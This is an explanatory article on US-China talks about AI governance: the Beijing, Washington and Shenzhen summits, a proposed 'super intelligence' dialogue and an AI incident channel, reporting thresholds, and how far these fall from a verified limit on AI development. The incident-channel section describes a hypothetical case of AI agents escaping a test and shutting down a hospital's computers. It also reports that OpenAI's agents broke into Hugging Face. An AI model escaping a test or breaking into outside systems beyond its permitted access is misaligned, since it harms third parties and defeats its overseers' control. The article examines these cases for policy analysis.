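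On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and both governments reported afterwards that the two had agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either country. The United States had already made the same commitment about its own weapons in 2022, and a leader has little reason to give a machine that power. Neither country can check whether the other complies, because nuclear command systems are among a government's most secret systems.

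### The Beijing summit

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

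Observers disagreed about how valuable this was. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford collection of specialists' views, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

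### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi came to Washington for a summit in late September. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which the United States had proposed in talks before the summit.

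The dialogue itself was hardly new, since China had confirmed in May that there would be one. The channel was the main addition.

The American fact sheet also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's statement of September 26 called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term, according to Reuters, but that is weaker than agreeing to use it. The term could cause confusion because most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so what American officials call a "super intelligence incident" could involve an ordinary coding assistant.

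Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the talks before the summit, gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's released text. Bessent expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

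Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They wrote that the countries were establishing a dialogue "on artificial intelligence" to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but did not mention the exchange of testing practices or the alert channel. A short news report can leave things out for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that Beijing sees the dialogue differently.

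### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

The two presidents thus discussed AI within the promised time. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue and, if they did, who took part.

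A day later Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to conventional war. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general and doesn't mention military operations. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

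Even Bessent's version doesn't define a "major" operation or specify how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on an AI system's advice is involved, but has about half a minute to consider each. The agreement also concerns the use of AI in war, so a country could comply with it while training more capable models as fast as it liked.

### How an incident channel would work

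Suppose a group of AI agents escapes from a test in California and shuts down computers in a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might think it was deliberate. If the channel worked, the developer would tell the American government, an American official would alert a counterpart in Beijing, and the two sides would share the information needed to stop the agents. Chinese officials could also use the channel to ask whether the attack was an accident before deciding how to respond.

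Being able to ask the other country about an attack may matter as much as being warned of one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't realise until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, the United States could not have given a useful warning for at least a week after the attack ended, but China could have asked for an explanation much sooner.

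Neither government has said publicly how the channel would operate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each country would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The existing rules were written for other purposes. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, which is too slow to prevent an international crisis. The companies' accord with the White House calls for them to watch for break-ins by their models but has no penalties. China's chatbot rules require companies to report illegal content, which is a different problem from an agent attacking foreign computers.

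The governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what notice each country would owe the other. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA he expected the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

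A low reporting threshold would give early warning of new kinds of failure but could overwhelm officials with minor reports. A high one would keep the channel free for emergencies, but each country would learn little from the other's near misses. Governments have written down such a threshold before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. However, a possible nuclear explosion is easier to recognise than a dangerous AI failure.

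The channel also needs people who can understand and answer the messages. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A channel can still fail if one government won't use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

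Protecting sensitive information may be the hardest part. A useful warning might specify which model escaped, how it got out and which software flaw it used. A rival would learn from the same details where the developer's security is weak and how to exploit the flaw.

Rules that protect secrets could lead to more warnings. Suppose American officials think a crisis caused by a misunderstanding would do 100 times as much harm as revealing the details of an incident. If they see a 5 percent chance of such a crisis, the expected harm from silence is five times the harm from giving notice, so they should tell China. At 0.5 percent, the expected harm from silence is only half the harm from giving notice, and they would probably keep quiet. But if the two countries had agreed on a short form of warning that revealed a quarter as much, giving notice would be the better choice even at 0.5 percent.

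The channel would be less useful for deliberate attacks, which Sisson treats as a separate category. A government that had ordered an attack wouldn't report it, and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident. The other government would then need evidence from the developer's records, which is much harder to get than a telephone call. The channel is more promising for warnings about criminals, whom both governments would usually want to stop.

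### What each government wants from the talks

Trump has rejected a slowdown and says the United States must win. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

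His officials have set similar limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Bessent sees the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that criminals or spies could use for hacking. These positions are compatible with warnings and shared testing methods, but hardly with a limit on how fast American companies develop AI.

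Xi asks for joint work on AI's security risks, while China's government objects to American chip controls. The latest control, the rule on overseas data centres, took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Cooperation on safety gives Beijing a reason to keep talking to an administration that might still loosen the controls, so its support for cooperation doesn't show whether it would accept limits on its own companies.

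The dispute over chips could also interrupt the safety talks. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense, as long as both sides can protect the information they exchange.

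The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response, which would address the missing threshold. At a low level, for instance, technical staff might exchange a short notice within a few days, while an attack on a power grid might require an immediate call between senior officials. Common terms would be useful even if neither government trusted the other, because a warning does little good if the recipient misunderstands it. But the two governments haven't yet agreed on a name for the technology, and agreeing on terms for its risks would require each to say which failures worry it most.

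Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told a panel that the September results of the talks might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reported. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government therefore has a reason to refuse a limit, since accepting one would mean giving up part of its lead for the United States and the chance of overtaking for China.

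McGuire's argument explains the record well, but the Trump administration also opposes binding limits on American companies for domestic reasons, and might do so even if China were far behind. A close race can also make an agreement more attractive, but only if both governments fear the race itself more than they seem to now.

McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the two countries to start by explaining how they see the dangers of advanced AI and what each can do within its own system to reduce them.

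### The distance from a verified limit

No known agreement between the two governments limits how fast either country develops AI. The table compares the public record up to the Shenzhen summit with what a verified limit would require.

| What a verified limit needs | What the two countries have agreed |
|---|---|
| A defined limit, such as a maximum amount of training compute or a level of capability | None |
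| Shared tests for dangerous capabilities | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices |
| A declared list of large data centres and chips | None |
| Inspectors or other monitoring | None |
| A way to ask about suspicious activity | A channel for incidents, with no published rules |
| A response to cheating that both sides believe in | None |

The exchange of testing practices may turn out to be the most useful item, because a limit based on capability would work only if American and Chinese evaluators could test the same model and get roughly the same result. They could start with models such as Kimi K3, whose weights both sides can already download, so neither would have to reveal a secret model. But a limit on development would also have to cover unreleased models, which the evaluators still couldn't access.

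The incident channel could also help inspectors. If satellite images showed an undeclared data centre, officials could ask about it before accusing the other country of cheating. But an answer would be useful only if someone could check it, and the September agreement is for reporting accidents, not for resolving suspicions of cheating.

During the Cold War, agreements to communicate came before agreements to limit weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Each could check those limits with its own satellites, because missile silos are large and hard to move. The United States and China would need much more help from each other to count chips inside buildings, and at the present rate of AI progress, nine years would be too long to wait for limits.
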